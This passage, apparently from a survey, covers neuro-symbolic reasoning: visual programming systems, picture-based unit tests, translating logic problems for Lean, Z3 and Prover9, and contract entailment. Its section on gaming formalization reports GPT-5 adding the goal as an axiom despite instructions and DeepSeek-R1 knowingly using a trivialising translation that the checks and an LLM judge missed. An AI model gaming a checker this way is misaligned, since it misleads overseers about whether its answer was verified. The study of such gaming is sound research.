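The separate table made the fault easy to isolate and repair. Yi and colleagues gave the shape classifier greyscale images, which raised accuracy on the reversed scenes to 98.4% without training on those scenes. They did not have to change the part that writes programs or the code that runs them.

### Language models as programmers

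NS-VQA can't answer a question about muffins, because its table has no entry for them. Later systems removed this limit by combining ready-made models. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which shows the language model GPT-3 a few example instructions, each paired with a hand-written program, and has it write a program for a new instruction. Each line calls one of 20 modules, such as an object detector, a cropping function or a model that answers simple questions about an image. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) describes a system that has OpenAI's Codex write ordinary Python from a description of the available functions.

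One of ViperGPT's questions is how many muffins each kid can have for it to be fair. Its program does three things:

1. Find "muffin" in the image, which returns 8 regions.
2. Find "kid", which returns 2 regions.
3. Divide 8 by 2 and return 4.

The "find" function accepts any short noun phrase, so it doesn't need the predefined list of concepts that a concept bottleneck model requires. Neither system needs training on the task. However, the language model writes the program without seeing the picture, so the muffin program would try to divide by zero if the picture contained no children.

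Surís and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". This guarantee covers the division but not how the neural detector arrived at 8 muffins. Some programs leave nearly all the work to a network. When asked about the competition between two skyscrapers, ViperGPT identifies the buildings and then has GPT-3 write the answer.

Errors also accumulate. If an answer depends on four vision calls, each independently right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time. On GQA, a dataset of photos with questions that take several steps to answer, ViperGPT scored 48.1%. BLIP-2, the model it calls for simple questions about images, scored 44.7% by itself, and the best model trained on GQA scored 72.1%.

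More recent systems differ in how much of the program they write from scratch. VisProg needs a new module for every new type of question, as *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) points out. *PyVision* (2025) has no fixed set of tools. Its model writes tools in Python to suit the question and the picture. *VisualCoding* (2026) uses labelled examples to refine one program for a whole family of tasks, then freezes it. A frozen program is much easier to audit because one careful review covers every later use.

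The systems also differ in whether the program determines the answer. In *VisualCoding*, the program's output is the answer as long as it is valid and the question is in scope. The method in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) turns the output of vision tools into structured cues, which a language model then reasons from. As with a chain of thought, the model's answer need not follow from the cues.

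### Right answers from wrong programs

If the program for the CLEVR question left out the line "filter size: large", the answer would still be red, because the scene has only one cylinder. The mistake could change the answer only if the scene also had a small cylinder. Yi and colleagues saw this kind of error in an older system, IEP, which tended to produce long, wrong programs that led to the right answer. Trained on 9,000 annotated programs, IEP recovered half of the true programs, while NS-VQA recovered nearly all.

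*Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a program written by a language model is wrong even though its answer is right. People checked 100 programs that had answered GQA questions correctly, all written by CodeLlama-7B, a small open-weight model. According to the abstract, 33% of the programs were wrong. The introduction gives 33% as the share that were right, but this must be a slip. It also gives the programs that needed significant rewriting as 70% of the wrong ones and 23% of the total, which is only possible if about a third were wrong.

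In a second evaluation, two experienced Python programmers graded 100 programs that had produced correct answers. They rated 77% fully correct, 9% partially correct and 14% incorrect. Their agreement on the four-point scale was weak, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The share of programs judged wrong therefore depends heavily on how strict the grader is.

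Gupta and Kembhavi found that wrong programs affected 16% of the GQA questions they analysed in 2022. That share has probably fallen since then, because language models have become much better at writing code. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports an inspection of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets, in which very few programs were wrong and most errors came from the vision models.

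### Unit tests made of pictures

Programmers use unit tests to check code on inputs for which they know the right output. Panagopoulou and colleagues automated this for visual programs:

1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible pictures, each with the answer it should produce.
2. A selection step picks five descriptions that cover the different answers and vary as much as possible.
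3. An image generator draws the pictures.
4. The system runs five candidate programs on them and keeps the one that passes the most tests.

For the cylinder question, a good test picture would contain a small and a large cylinder with differently coloured metal objects beside them. A program without the size filter would probably fail this test. The tests work best when the language model writes them without seeing the candidate programs, at least when there are many tests and candidates.

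With this selection, among programs that gave the right answer, the share that were fully correct rose from 77% to 86%, and the share that were incorrect fell from 14% to 5%. The most common remaining fault was a missing check, such as failing to test whether a list is empty, rather than bad logic. CodeLlama-7B's accuracy on GQA rose from 36.0% to 49.3%. But taking the most common answer from five programs, without any tests, gave 42.5%, so about half of the gain came from having more candidates.

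People judged only 75% of the tests correct. The faulty ones mostly had a generated picture that lacked an object it should have contained. A correct program can also fail a good test if a vision model misreads the picture. Panagopoulou and colleagues inspected 40 programs that had failed their tests despite answering correctly, and judged 65% of those programs unreliable. A failed test is therefore a good reason to review a program, but a weak reason to reject it.

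*PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses simpler tests of the output's type, format and meaning, such as checking that the answer to a question about colour is a colour. This raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6 points to 46.1%. The colour test can't detect the missing size filter, because it accepts any colour. *VDebugger* (2024) trains a model to find and fix faults using the values that appear as a program runs. The model receives only text, so it can't check the result of a vision call against the picture.

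### Finding the faulty step

With a trace, an investigator can check the program against the question and each value against the picture. They can then rerun the program with corrected values to see whether a particular mistake affected the answer.

*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* gives an example of a faulty vision call. The question is whether a picture contains a laptop or a chair made of plastic. VisProg's program correctly locates both objects, crops the image around each and queries a vision model about the material. For the laptop, the model gives "no" a score of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, and the final answer is incorrectly "no". Changing the laptop result to "yes" corrects the final answer, so the error came from the vision call rather than the program. If the chair had been plastic, the final answer would have been right despite this error,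 and a review of only wrong answers would have missed it.

In other cases the picture is ambiguous. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of supplying symbols to a fixed program: training a network through the program, using a system called Scallop, and asking a pretrained model, such as Google's Gemini. In one photo, a folded leaf looks oblong. Gemini called it oblong, which led to the wrong species. The network trained with Scallop called it elliptical, which is right for the species but not apparent in the photo.

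Stein and colleagues then had people examine leaves that Scallop had classified correctly and Gemini had not. People judged Scallop's description of the leaf's edge wrong in 59% of cases and its description of the shape wrong in 60%. On texture, they agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.05). A program that depends on texture cannot work reliably from these photos, whichever model describes the texture.

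Errors are hardest to find when they cancel out. In the CLEVR scene, suppose the program omits "filter material: metal" and the detector also misses the blue rubber sphere. The program then finds only the red cube to the left of the cylinder and still correctly answers "red". If a developer fixes only the detector, the program finds two objects where it needs exactly one and fails, so the system becomes less accurate until someone also repairs the program.

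Stein and colleagues found a real case of a false fact leading to a right answer in CLUTRR, a set of text puzzles about family relationships. Gemini extracted the right facts, but the program's rules were too limited to derive the answer from them. Scallop produced the false fact that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, which led the same program to the right answer.

Among questions that Scallop answered correctly and the Gemini-based system did not, Scallop's symbols were all correct in 0% of cases on CLUTRR, 14% on CLEVR and 16% on the leaves. This suggests that better recognition was rarely the reason for Scallop's advantage on these questions. The figures are only weak evidence about Scallop's answers in general, because they cover only questions on which the two systems differed in this way.

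### Pretrained models that supply concepts and rules

The best pretrained models beat the best trained systems by 39 percentage points on CLUTRR and 15 on CLEVR. On the other three benchmarks, the trained systems led by 11 to 31 points, though the gap generally narrowed as the pretrained models got larger. Stein and colleagues conclude that the main problem is now deciding which symbols and which program a task needs, rather than recognising the symbols.

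In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) automated both decisions. Their system receives, for example, six pictures that follow a hidden rule and six that do not. A pretrained vision-language model proposes objects, properties and actions that might matter, then reports which appear in each picture. The system then searches through programs that combine these concepts with operations such as "and", "not" and counting, and picks the one that classifies the most examples correctly.

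Ties go to the more probable program, and a program is more probable if its concepts are typical of the positive pictures. A concept's weight is the share of positive pictures that contain it, multiplied by the share of its appearances that are in positive pictures. If candles appear in all six positive pictures and three negative ones, their weight is 1 × 6/9, or about 0.67. If birthday cakes appear in all six positive pictures and no negative ones, their weight is 1.

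The search raised average accuracy across five datasets by 5.5 to 13.5 points for the five models tested, compared with asking the same model for a rule directly. Two of the models did worse on a dataset with many labelling errors, where the search fitted the wrong labels. On the two datasets with the most complex rules, GPT-5 scored 81.8% and 68.3% using the search without extended reasoning, and 78.5% and 65.0% using extended reasoning alone. These differences come from single runs on 10 and 3 tasks, so they are weak evidence of an advantage in accuracy. The reduction in computation was much clearer. On the first dataset, the search used roughly 17,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 116,000 for extended reasoning.

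The programs can still be wrong in ways that the examples don't reveal. For the concept "carrying a surfboard", one model's program checked only whether someone was holding something, which fitted 96% of 20 examples. With 100 examples, the search found a program that mentioned the surfboard. In another task, programs relied on the colours red and gold, which happened to correlate with the right label in the examples. Because the programs were readable, the researchers noticed this and removed the two colours from the list of concepts, which improved accuracy by 13.3%.

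A model does worse when it proposes concepts without looking at any pictures. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) found that rules written this way contained concepts absent from the test images. Its method instead extracts concepts from a sample of training images, then composes rules from those concepts.

Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested rule-writing separately. They gave language models the names and meanings of all the variables and a plain-language description of the rule, and asked for a logical formula. They scored each formula by comparing the combinations of values it allows with those the correct formula allows. For example, the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise must go, allows four of the eight combinations of pedestrian, red light and stop. A formula that omits "otherwise must go"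 allows a fifth, in which the car stops with neither a pedestrian nor a red light. Its precision is 4/5, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.89.

Across 18 tasks, the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.79 over various prompts and output formats. With the most successful prompt and format, it produced a usable formula for every task, and 16 of the 18 were equivalent to the experts', including those for the BDD-OIA driving data. Two smaller models failed to produce a usable formula for 6 and 7 of the tasks, respectively. Systems trained with the usable formulas had F1 scores that were on average less than 0.03 below those of systems trained with the experts' formulas.

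Formulas that allowed invalid combinations did little harm, because training can teach the network to avoid them. Excluding valid combinations is more dangerous, because the system can then never predict them. One formula that allowed only 2% of the valid combinations lowered F1 by 0.11.

This is good evidence that language models can write the rules once somebody has chosen the concepts, but it doesn't show that they can choose the concepts or recognise them in images. Researchers don't yet know whether pretrained models themselves learn reasoning shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues expect that answering this will require extending the current theory.

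## Translating logic problems for a proof checker

Bortolotti and colleagues gave language models a list of named variables when asking them to write rules. A logic problem in plain English has no such list, so the model has to choose the symbols as well as write the formulas. A solver or proof checker then works out what follows from the formulas.

Three papers introduced this translate-and-solve pipeline for general logic problems in 2023. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) returns the solver's error messages to the language model, which can use them to repair its formulas. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) translates each problem ten times and takes the most common verdict. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) turns every problem into constraints for Microsoft's automated solver Z3, and handles arithmetic word problems as well as logic.

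Ye and colleagues measured how much each half of the pipeline contributes. On word problems that require a system of equations, accuracy was 46.5% with an ordinary chain of thought, 54.5% when the model wrote the equations first and then solved them in words, and 69.4% when Z3 solved them.

### One problem from English to verdict

Pan and colleagues show how GPT-4 translated a puzzle about Karen, who watches Netflix. These are the parts that matter for the answer:

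| English | Formula, for every x |
|---|---|
| If a Netflix show is popular, Karen will binge-watch it. | NetflixShow(x) and Popular(x) → BingeWatch(Karen, x) |
| If and only if Karen binge-watches a Netflix show, she will download it. | NetflixShow(x) and BingeWatch(Karen, x) ↔ Download(Karen, x) |
| "Black Mirror" is a Netflix show that Karen does not download. | NetflixShow(BlackMirror) and not Download(Karen, BlackMirror) |
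| Is "Black Mirror" popular? | Popular(BlackMirror) |

The formulas go to Prover9, an automated theorem prover, which proves a statement by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. It can disprove "Black Mirror is popular" as follows:

1. Assume that "Black Mirror" is popular.
2. It is a Netflix show, so Karen binge-watches it.
3. She therefore downloads it.
4. The premises state that she does not download it, which is a contradiction.

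The verdict is False. It would be True if assuming the show is unpopular led to a contradiction, and Uncertain if neither assumption led to one.

GPT-4's second formula is slightly wrong because it implies that Karen downloads only Netflix shows, which the English sentence doesn't say. If the puzzle added that she downloads a podcast, the solver would conclude that the podcast is a Netflix show. The error doesn't change the answer to the question about "Black Mirror", so nobody would notice it from the verdict.

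### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

The most common fault that Olausson and colleagues describe is lost information. In one problem, people who read a book gain knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The formulas never state that Harry is a person, so Prover9 answers Uncertain. (Missing premises are a bigger problem in legal texts, where *Know Your Limits* (2026) finds solvers more cautious than language models for this reason.)

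When translation loses information, a system gives fewer verdicts of True or False. On FOLIO, a collection of logic problems written by experts, LINC with GPT-4 was right in 93% of the cases where it answered True or False, compared with 81% for GPT-4's chain of thought. But LINC correctly identified only 60% of the problems whose answer was True or False, while chain of thought identified 75%. Overall accuracy was about the same.

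A reversed implication or an added premise is more dangerous because it can produce a definite verdict that the problem does not support. In another problem from Olausson and colleagues, simplified here, international students have either an F1 or a J1 visa, and those with an F1 visa must apply for a permit if they want to work. Mike is an international student who must apply for a permit if he wants to work. The premises leave open whether students with J1 visas also need a permit, so it is uncertain whether Mike has an F1 visa. GPT-4's chain of thought concluded that he does.

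If a translator makes the same mistake in a formula, the prover will turn it into a valid proof.

| Translation | What the prover can derive |
|---|---|
| F1 visa → needs permit; Mike needs permit | Nothing about Mike's visa |
| Needs permit → F1 visa; Mike needs permit | Mike has an F1 visa |
| F1 visa → needs permit; Mike needs permit; added: J1 visa → needs no permit | Mike has an F1 visa, since he has one of the two and it can't be a J1 |

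In the last row, the translation of every original premise is correct. The added rule may be true in the real world, but the problem doesn't state it.

Making a formalization run doesn't fix such errors, because error messages identify malformed formulas but not formulas that mean the wrong thing. Pan and colleagues tested repair on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical questions from the US law school admission test. Repair raised the share of GPT-4's formalizations that ran from 32.6% to 39.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%.

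### Do models game the checker?

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could make the proof easier by choosing convenient premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this. They gave the models 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from the Multi-LogiEval collection, and had them write code for the proof checker Lean, with each premise as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it cannot check whether the axioms match the English text.

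Kim and colleagues sort the possible errors into four categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "If P then Q" becomes "if Q then P"; "every" becomes "some"; "likes" becomes "loves" |
| Fabrication | An axiom that the problem does not state, including the conclusion itself |
| Omission | A missing premise, or a rule without its condition |
| Contradiction | Axioms that contradict each other, from which any statement follows |

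They count an error as gaming only if it lets a proof succeed that would fail under a faithful translation. Leaving out a necessary premise, for example, usually prevents a proof and so isn't gaming. The definition doesn't require the model to have intended anything.

The experiment had four settings, and the researchers ran each three times:

- **Baseline:** the model translates the problem, attempts a proof and answers True, False or Uncertain.
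- **Directed:** the model must prove a specified answer or report failure. Each problem appears twice, once with True as the target and once with False.
- **Nudged:** the same, but with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough, and without an example of reporting failure.
- **Two-stage:** the model first writes the axioms and the conclusion, with a placeholder for the proof. A second call then has to supply the proof without changing them.

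Kim and colleagues looked for three warning signs. The first was a wrong answer, where the code compiled but the model's True or False differed from the benchmark's label. The second was success in both directions on the same problem. If the premises are consistent, a faithful translation can support at most one direction, so the two translations must have differed. The third was a change to the axioms between the two stages. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the flagged cases.

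### Results when one pass did everything

In the baseline, directed and nudged settings, 87 to 99% of the outputs compiled. Compiling is a weak test, because a model that answers Uncertain can submit axioms without a proof. In the baseline setting, the models answered Uncertain in 27 to 43% of cases, and 94 to 98% of their True and False answers were correct. When the researchers asked for a proof of the wrong answer, the models mostly reported failure.

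Claude examined 124 wrong answers from these settings and judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from a faithful translation shouldn't give a wrong answer, so many of these cases must involve a faulty problem, an answer that didn't match the proof or an error that Claude missed. Some certainly involved faulty problems, since seven problems had contradictory premises and one had the wrong label. In several FOLIO problems, for example, James both works in the lab and does not, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Each model had proved both directions for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems in each of the directed and nudged settings before the researchers excluded the eight faulty problems, and for 0 to 4 afterwards.

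Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in the one-pass settings, but the hint may have had some effect. Of the 49 translations that led to wrong answers in the nudged setting, Claude judged 17 unfaithful, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two settings. These numbers are small and include only errors that led to a wrong answer.

### Results when translation and proof were separate

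Fixing the axioms before the proof might seem to be a good safeguard, but it made the results worse. These are the figures for FOLIO:

| Model | Setting | Accuracy | Share of True and False answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Baseline | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | Two-stage | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Baseline | 86.6% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two-stage | 76.4% | 78.2% |

GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions not to change them. Two of these cases came from faulty problems, and Claude classified the other 105. In 59 of them, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom, which makes the proof trivial. It added common knowledge in 17 cases, an invented fact in 13 and a contradiction in 12.

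GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. It added them in 88 problems, and in 73 of these it did so in some runs but not in others. The runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the runs without one.

The design of the experiment probably encouraged this. In the second call, the model was instructed to replace the placeholder with a valid proof and could not correct the translation. If the right answer is Uncertain, no legitimate proof exists. Such problems account for 90 of GPT-5's 111 wrong answers on FOLIO in this setting. The model could still answer Uncertain, but the results are better evidence of how GPT-5 handles an impossible request than of a general tendency to cheat.

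DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms. Its errors were in the translation, where comparing the two stages can't reveal them. The evidence for this pattern comes from individual cases, because nobody can count the mistranslations that the checks miss.

### Case 177

The clearest example is a FOLIO problem about the Olympics. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion, which the benchmark labels True, is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Because the premise is about a place and the conclusion is about an event, the proof needs a bridging rule: if an event took place somewhere and a country won the most medals there, the country won the most medals at that event.

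GPT-5 kept the distinction, writing the axiom as "WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo" and the goal as "WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics". Without the bridging rule, it could not derive the goal from the axiom, so at the proof stage it added the goal as another axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 answered Uncertain, with a note that the added axiom was not legitimate.

DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences as "wonMostMedals US lastOlympic". This made the axiom and the goal identical, so the proof just repeated the axiom. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway and answered True.

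None of the three warning signs applies to DeepSeek-R1's output. The answer matches the label, the proof stage changed nothing, and the two-stage setting doesn't ask for proofs in both directions. Even a directed test would probably have missed the error, since a model that consistently mistranslates the premise the same way will succeed only when the target is True. Claude also missed the error. On accuracy alone, the model with the unfaithful translation did better than the one with the faithful translation.

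Most people would read the sentence the same way DeepSeek-R1 did, which is partly why the error is hard to detect. The error is that DeepSeek-R1 made the step from the place to the event while translating, where Lean cannot check it.

Detection would be even harder outside a benchmark, where there is no label to compare the answer with. Claude, acting as the judge, cannot replace the label. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its classifications by hand, they found that it had missed six errors and rejected some correct formulas. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The case was flagged because the answer was wrong, but Claude still overlooked the mistranslation.

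### Drafting many translations and discarding bad ones

A solver can detect some bad translations without access to the right answer. SatLM gave no answer when its formulas contradicted each other or allowed several solutions. On word problems with systems of equations, it answered 90% of the problems, and 77% of those answers were correct, compared with 96% and 45% for ordinary programs written by the same model.

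*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines this check with repeated attempts. A language model drafts 20 plans for formalizing a multiple-choice problem and turns each plan into a program. The solver then finds which answer choices are compatible with each program. The method discards any program that allows no choice or more than one, and takes the most common answer among the rest.

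Suppose three people give talks. Ana speaks before Ben, Cy speaks first, and the question is who speaks last.

| Translation | Possible last speakers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Ben | Kept |
| Omits "Cy speaks first" | Ben or Cy | Discarded |
| Adds "Ana speaks first" | None | Discarded |
| Reverses the order of Ana and Ben | Ana | Kept |

The reversed translation passes because it is consistent and gives exactly one answer. The vote removes it only if the model makes this mistake less often than it translates correctly.

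On AR-LSAT, discarding bad programs raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without this step, going from 10 programs to 20 added less than one point. Discarding bad programs made almost no difference on three easier benchmarks. GPT-4 still failed on 51 of the 230 AR-LSAT problems in the failure analysis. In 19 of these, no program survived, which at least alerts the user to the failure. In the other 32, the vote among surviving programs produced a wrong answer. The method also requires every question to have exactly one right answer, which most questions outside exams don't have.

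The gain in accuracy shrinks as models improve. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 83.0% with a chain of thought to 93.8% with ten drafted programs, but the newer Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% with a chain of thought and 95.4% with the programs. With GPT-4o, twenty programs used about 125,000 tokens per problem, three times as many as twenty chains of thought. For the strongest models, the main reason to use a solver on such problems is to get a derivation that someone can check.

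### Choosing between translations that disagree

Majority voting treats all errors alike, but in some applications one kind of error is much worse than another. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, consider the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. One candidate formula requires the client and the server to show each other certificates. A looser one accepts any valid credentials. If the formula is used to block requests, making it too loose lets attackers in, which is worse than the inconvenience of making it too strict.

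The method uses a solver to order the candidates from strict to loose. It starts with a strict candidate that guarantees the rule and moves to a looser one only if a language model judges that the additional requests would still satisfy the rule. Here, the model would have to decide whether a request with an API key but no certificate counts as authenticated. If it wrongly classifies the request as unauthenticated, the result is stricter than necessary but still safe.

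In 20 cases of cloud security rules that experts assessed, the method always chose a safe formula, while majority voting chose an unsafe one in 25%. When the researchers asked the same language model about each candidate separately, it chose an unsafe formula in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. Acar and Goldweber confirmed that the method made three unsafe choices among 152 further statements, but there may be more, because they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged.

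*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks translations without a language model. Its program uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver tests whether the proposed formula is equivalent to one of them. The check allows several readings because a sentence such as "Every student read a book" can mean either that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. If the grammar cannot cover the sentence, the program abstains.

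Clark and Katz's system answered a question only if every premise passed this check. On three benchmarks, all its answers were correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions. On the first benchmark, using the first translation that ran instead gave correct answers to 76.5% of all questions, and 85.2% of the answers given were correct. Small language models did far worse as judges. On a set of deliberately difficult sentences, the best one accepted half of the wrong formulas. Round-trip checks, which translate the formula back into English, also did poorly.

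The grammar can still accept an unintended meaning. For example, it allowed "some A is not P" to mean that no A is P, which is grammatically possible but rarely what speakers mean. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), the user makes the final choice. The system finds a situation in which the two remaining candidates disagree, such as inserting an empty value into a list, and the user says whether the intended rule allows it. This is much easier than reading two formulas, although the experiments replaced real users with an automatic stand-in that had the right answer.

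### What the formulas show about the model's reasoning

A checked proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the formulas, and rerunning the solver without a premise shows whether the conclusion depends on that premise. As with any concept extractor, neither check shows how the language model arrived at the formulas.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that models asked only to translate a problem routinely solve it first in their reasoning trace. In one example, a model asked to formalize a scheduling problem worked out everyone's free time and chose the meeting slot before it wrote the program. A program written afterwards may just print that answer. Such a program will run without errors, but the solver contributes nothing, so the answer is only as reliable as the model's own reasoning.

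An auditor can detect a program of this kind by changing a constraint. If the auditor deletes "Cy speaks first" from the program about the three talks and it still prints "Ben" as the only possible answer, the constraints did not produce the answer. The test doesn't work if the model first picks an answer and then chooses formulas that imply it, because the solver does derive the answer from those formulas, and changing them changes the result. One way to look for this is to have the model translate the premises again without seeing the question, then compare this translation with the original.

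Researchers also use formalization to check a chain of thought one step at a time, and a translation error can then hide a reasoning error. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls it silent correction when the translator turns an invalid step into a true formal statement. Suppose a model argues that x must be 3 because x² = 9, overlooking −3. If the translator adds the assumption that x is positive, the proof checker will accept the step even though the model's argument was invalid.

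## Reading contracts and statutes with a solver

Textbook logic problems are meant to contain every premise their answers need, although the Olympics problem shows that some don't. Contracts and statutes leave out far more, because their drafters expect readers to know how business and the law normally work. *Know Your Limits*, a study of how language models reason about contracts, cites an agreement that "may be terminated with 30 days written notice". The clause doesn't specify who may give notice, but most readers would assume that the company can terminate the agreement. A solver can conclude this only if someone adds the missing premise.

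### Entailment as unsatisfiability

Let P be a contract clause and H a hypothesis about what it implies. The possible verdicts correspond to True, False and Uncertain in the puzzle about Karen:

- P entails H if P and not-H cannot both be true.
- P contradicts H if P and H cannot both be true.
- Otherwise, the verdict is neutral.

One clause in the study lets the recipient of confidential information use it only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. In simplified form, for every purpose x:

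| | Formula |
|---|---|
| P (clause) | MayUse(x) → DisclosedFor(x) |
| H (hypothesis) | MayUse(x) → StatedInAgreement(x) |

To test for entailment, the solver looks for a situation in which P is true and H is false. In one such situation, the parties agreed by phone that the recipient would use some drawings to prepare a bid, but the written agreement never mentions bids. The recipient may then use the drawings for a purpose the agreement does not state. P and H can also both be true, since the agreement could have mentioned the bid, so the verdict is neutral.

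The missing premise, A, is that the agreement states every purpose for which a party discloses information: DisclosedFor(x) → StatedInAgreement(x). With A added, the phone call is no longer a counterexample. Any permitted purpose must be one for which the party disclosed the information, so the agreement must state it. P, A and not-H cannot all be true, so the verdict changes to entailment. The conclusion depends on both the clause and A, but nothing in the clause supports A.

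A solver's "unsatisfiable" verdict is reliable about the formulas it was given. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which uses encoded law to train legal AI, notes that Z3's procedures for linear arithmetic are sound, meaning that they never report a contradiction where there is none.

### Which clauses a conclusion rests on

When a set of formulas cannot all be true together, many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, which *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines as a subset that is unsatisfiable by itself. In the example, the core consists of P, A and not-H. If every formula taken from the contract is labeled with its clause number, a reviewer can use the core to trace the conclusion to specific clauses. A would have no clause number, so the reviewer could see that it had been added. This safeguard fails if the translator builds the extra assumption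 into the formula for P.

A core may include formulas that the contradiction doesn't need. A program can shrink the core by leaving out one formula at a time and running the solver again. If the remaining formulas are still unsatisfiable, the program discards the formula it left out. Otherwise, it puts the formula back. The result is a minimal core, in which removing any formula eliminates the contradiction.

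The same conclusion can have several minimal cores. Suppose an agreement has these clauses, and the question is whether the recipient may show confidential source code to a consultant:

1. Consultants do not count as employees.
2. The recipient may show confidential information only to employees.
3. The recipient may not show source code to anyone.

Clauses 1 and 2 together rule out the disclosure, and so does clause 3 alone. A solver usually returns just one core, and which one depends on how its search runs. A lawyer who saw only clauses 1 and 2 might tell the client that deleting clause 2 would allow the disclosure, when clause 3 would still forbid it.

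A core therefore supports the claim that certain clauses are enough for the conclusion, but not that the conclusion needs them. Rerunning the solver without one of the clauses doesn't settle whether that clause is needed here. The conclusion still follows whichever single clause is deleted, and this might suggest that none of the three matters. Listing every minimal core would show how the conclusion depends on the clauses, but a long contract can have a huge number of minimal cores.

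*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) uses cores to analyse breaches of financial regulations. The system first checks that the encoded statutes are consistent, since contradictory statutes would make every company a violator. It then adds the facts of a case. If the result is unsatisfiable, the company broke the law, and the core lists the conflicting provisions and facts. The system also searches for the smallest change to the facts that would have made the company compliant. LexGuard, the system in *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), uses cores to settle arguments between AI prosecutor and defence agents. The agents propose facts and statutes, and when their proposals conflict, the core identifies the facts responsible.

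### Relabelling a contract dataset

ContractNLI is a public dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Its labels record whether a contract, as a reader would normally interpret it, entails, contradicts or is neutral about a hypothesis. *Know Your Limits* relabelled 400 examples using the stricter definitions above.

| Change of label | Examples |
|---|---|
| Entailment to neutral | 71 |
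| Contradiction to neutral | 18 |
| Neutral to entailment | 14 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment to contradiction, or the reverse | 2 |

In total, 109 labels (27%) changed, mostly to neutral, because an inference depended on something the contract did not state. The researchers then wrote variants of some hypotheses that supplied the missing information, bringing the dataset to 610 examples.

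Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of labels, with a kappa of 0.627. A logician resolved their disagreements, which were mostly about whether an example was entailment or neutral. Even people with training in formal reasoning often couldn't tell whether a long sentence supported a conclusion without further assumptions. Because so many labels are debatable, a difference of a few points between systems is weak evidence that one is better.

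The study tested five language models in three ways. Each model answered directly, translated the text into formulas and reasoned over them itself, or translated the text into formulas and passed them to Z3 to solve. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
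| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Z3 scored lower than the model's own reasoning in every row, partly because many of the programs never ran. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs were still unusable, and the study counted them as wrong. Z3's answer was correct for about 59% of the programs that ran.

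Using Z3 also changed the kinds of errors. When DeepSeek answered directly, it reported an entailment that wasn't there in 12.1% of all examples and missed a real one in 9.8%. With Z3, the figures were 1.1% and 21.5%. A company that wants to avoid relying on rights it doesn't have might prefer to use Z3 despite the lower accuracy.

The result for Claude is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Z3's reported accuracy of 74.5% implies a 25.5% error rate, but the breakdown of its errors by type adds up to only 12%. If the breakdown is right, Z3's accuracy was 88%, higher than Claude's own 83.0%.

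Translation can also add too much. One clause requires a party to return materials on request, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may keep some of the information afterwards. A model's formulas included permissions and obligations that were not in the clause, such as duties that continue after the contract ends. The prompt required background assumptions to be written as formulas, because the solver needs them, but provided no reliable way to tell a reasonable assumption from an invented one.

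### Verdicts reported without running the solver
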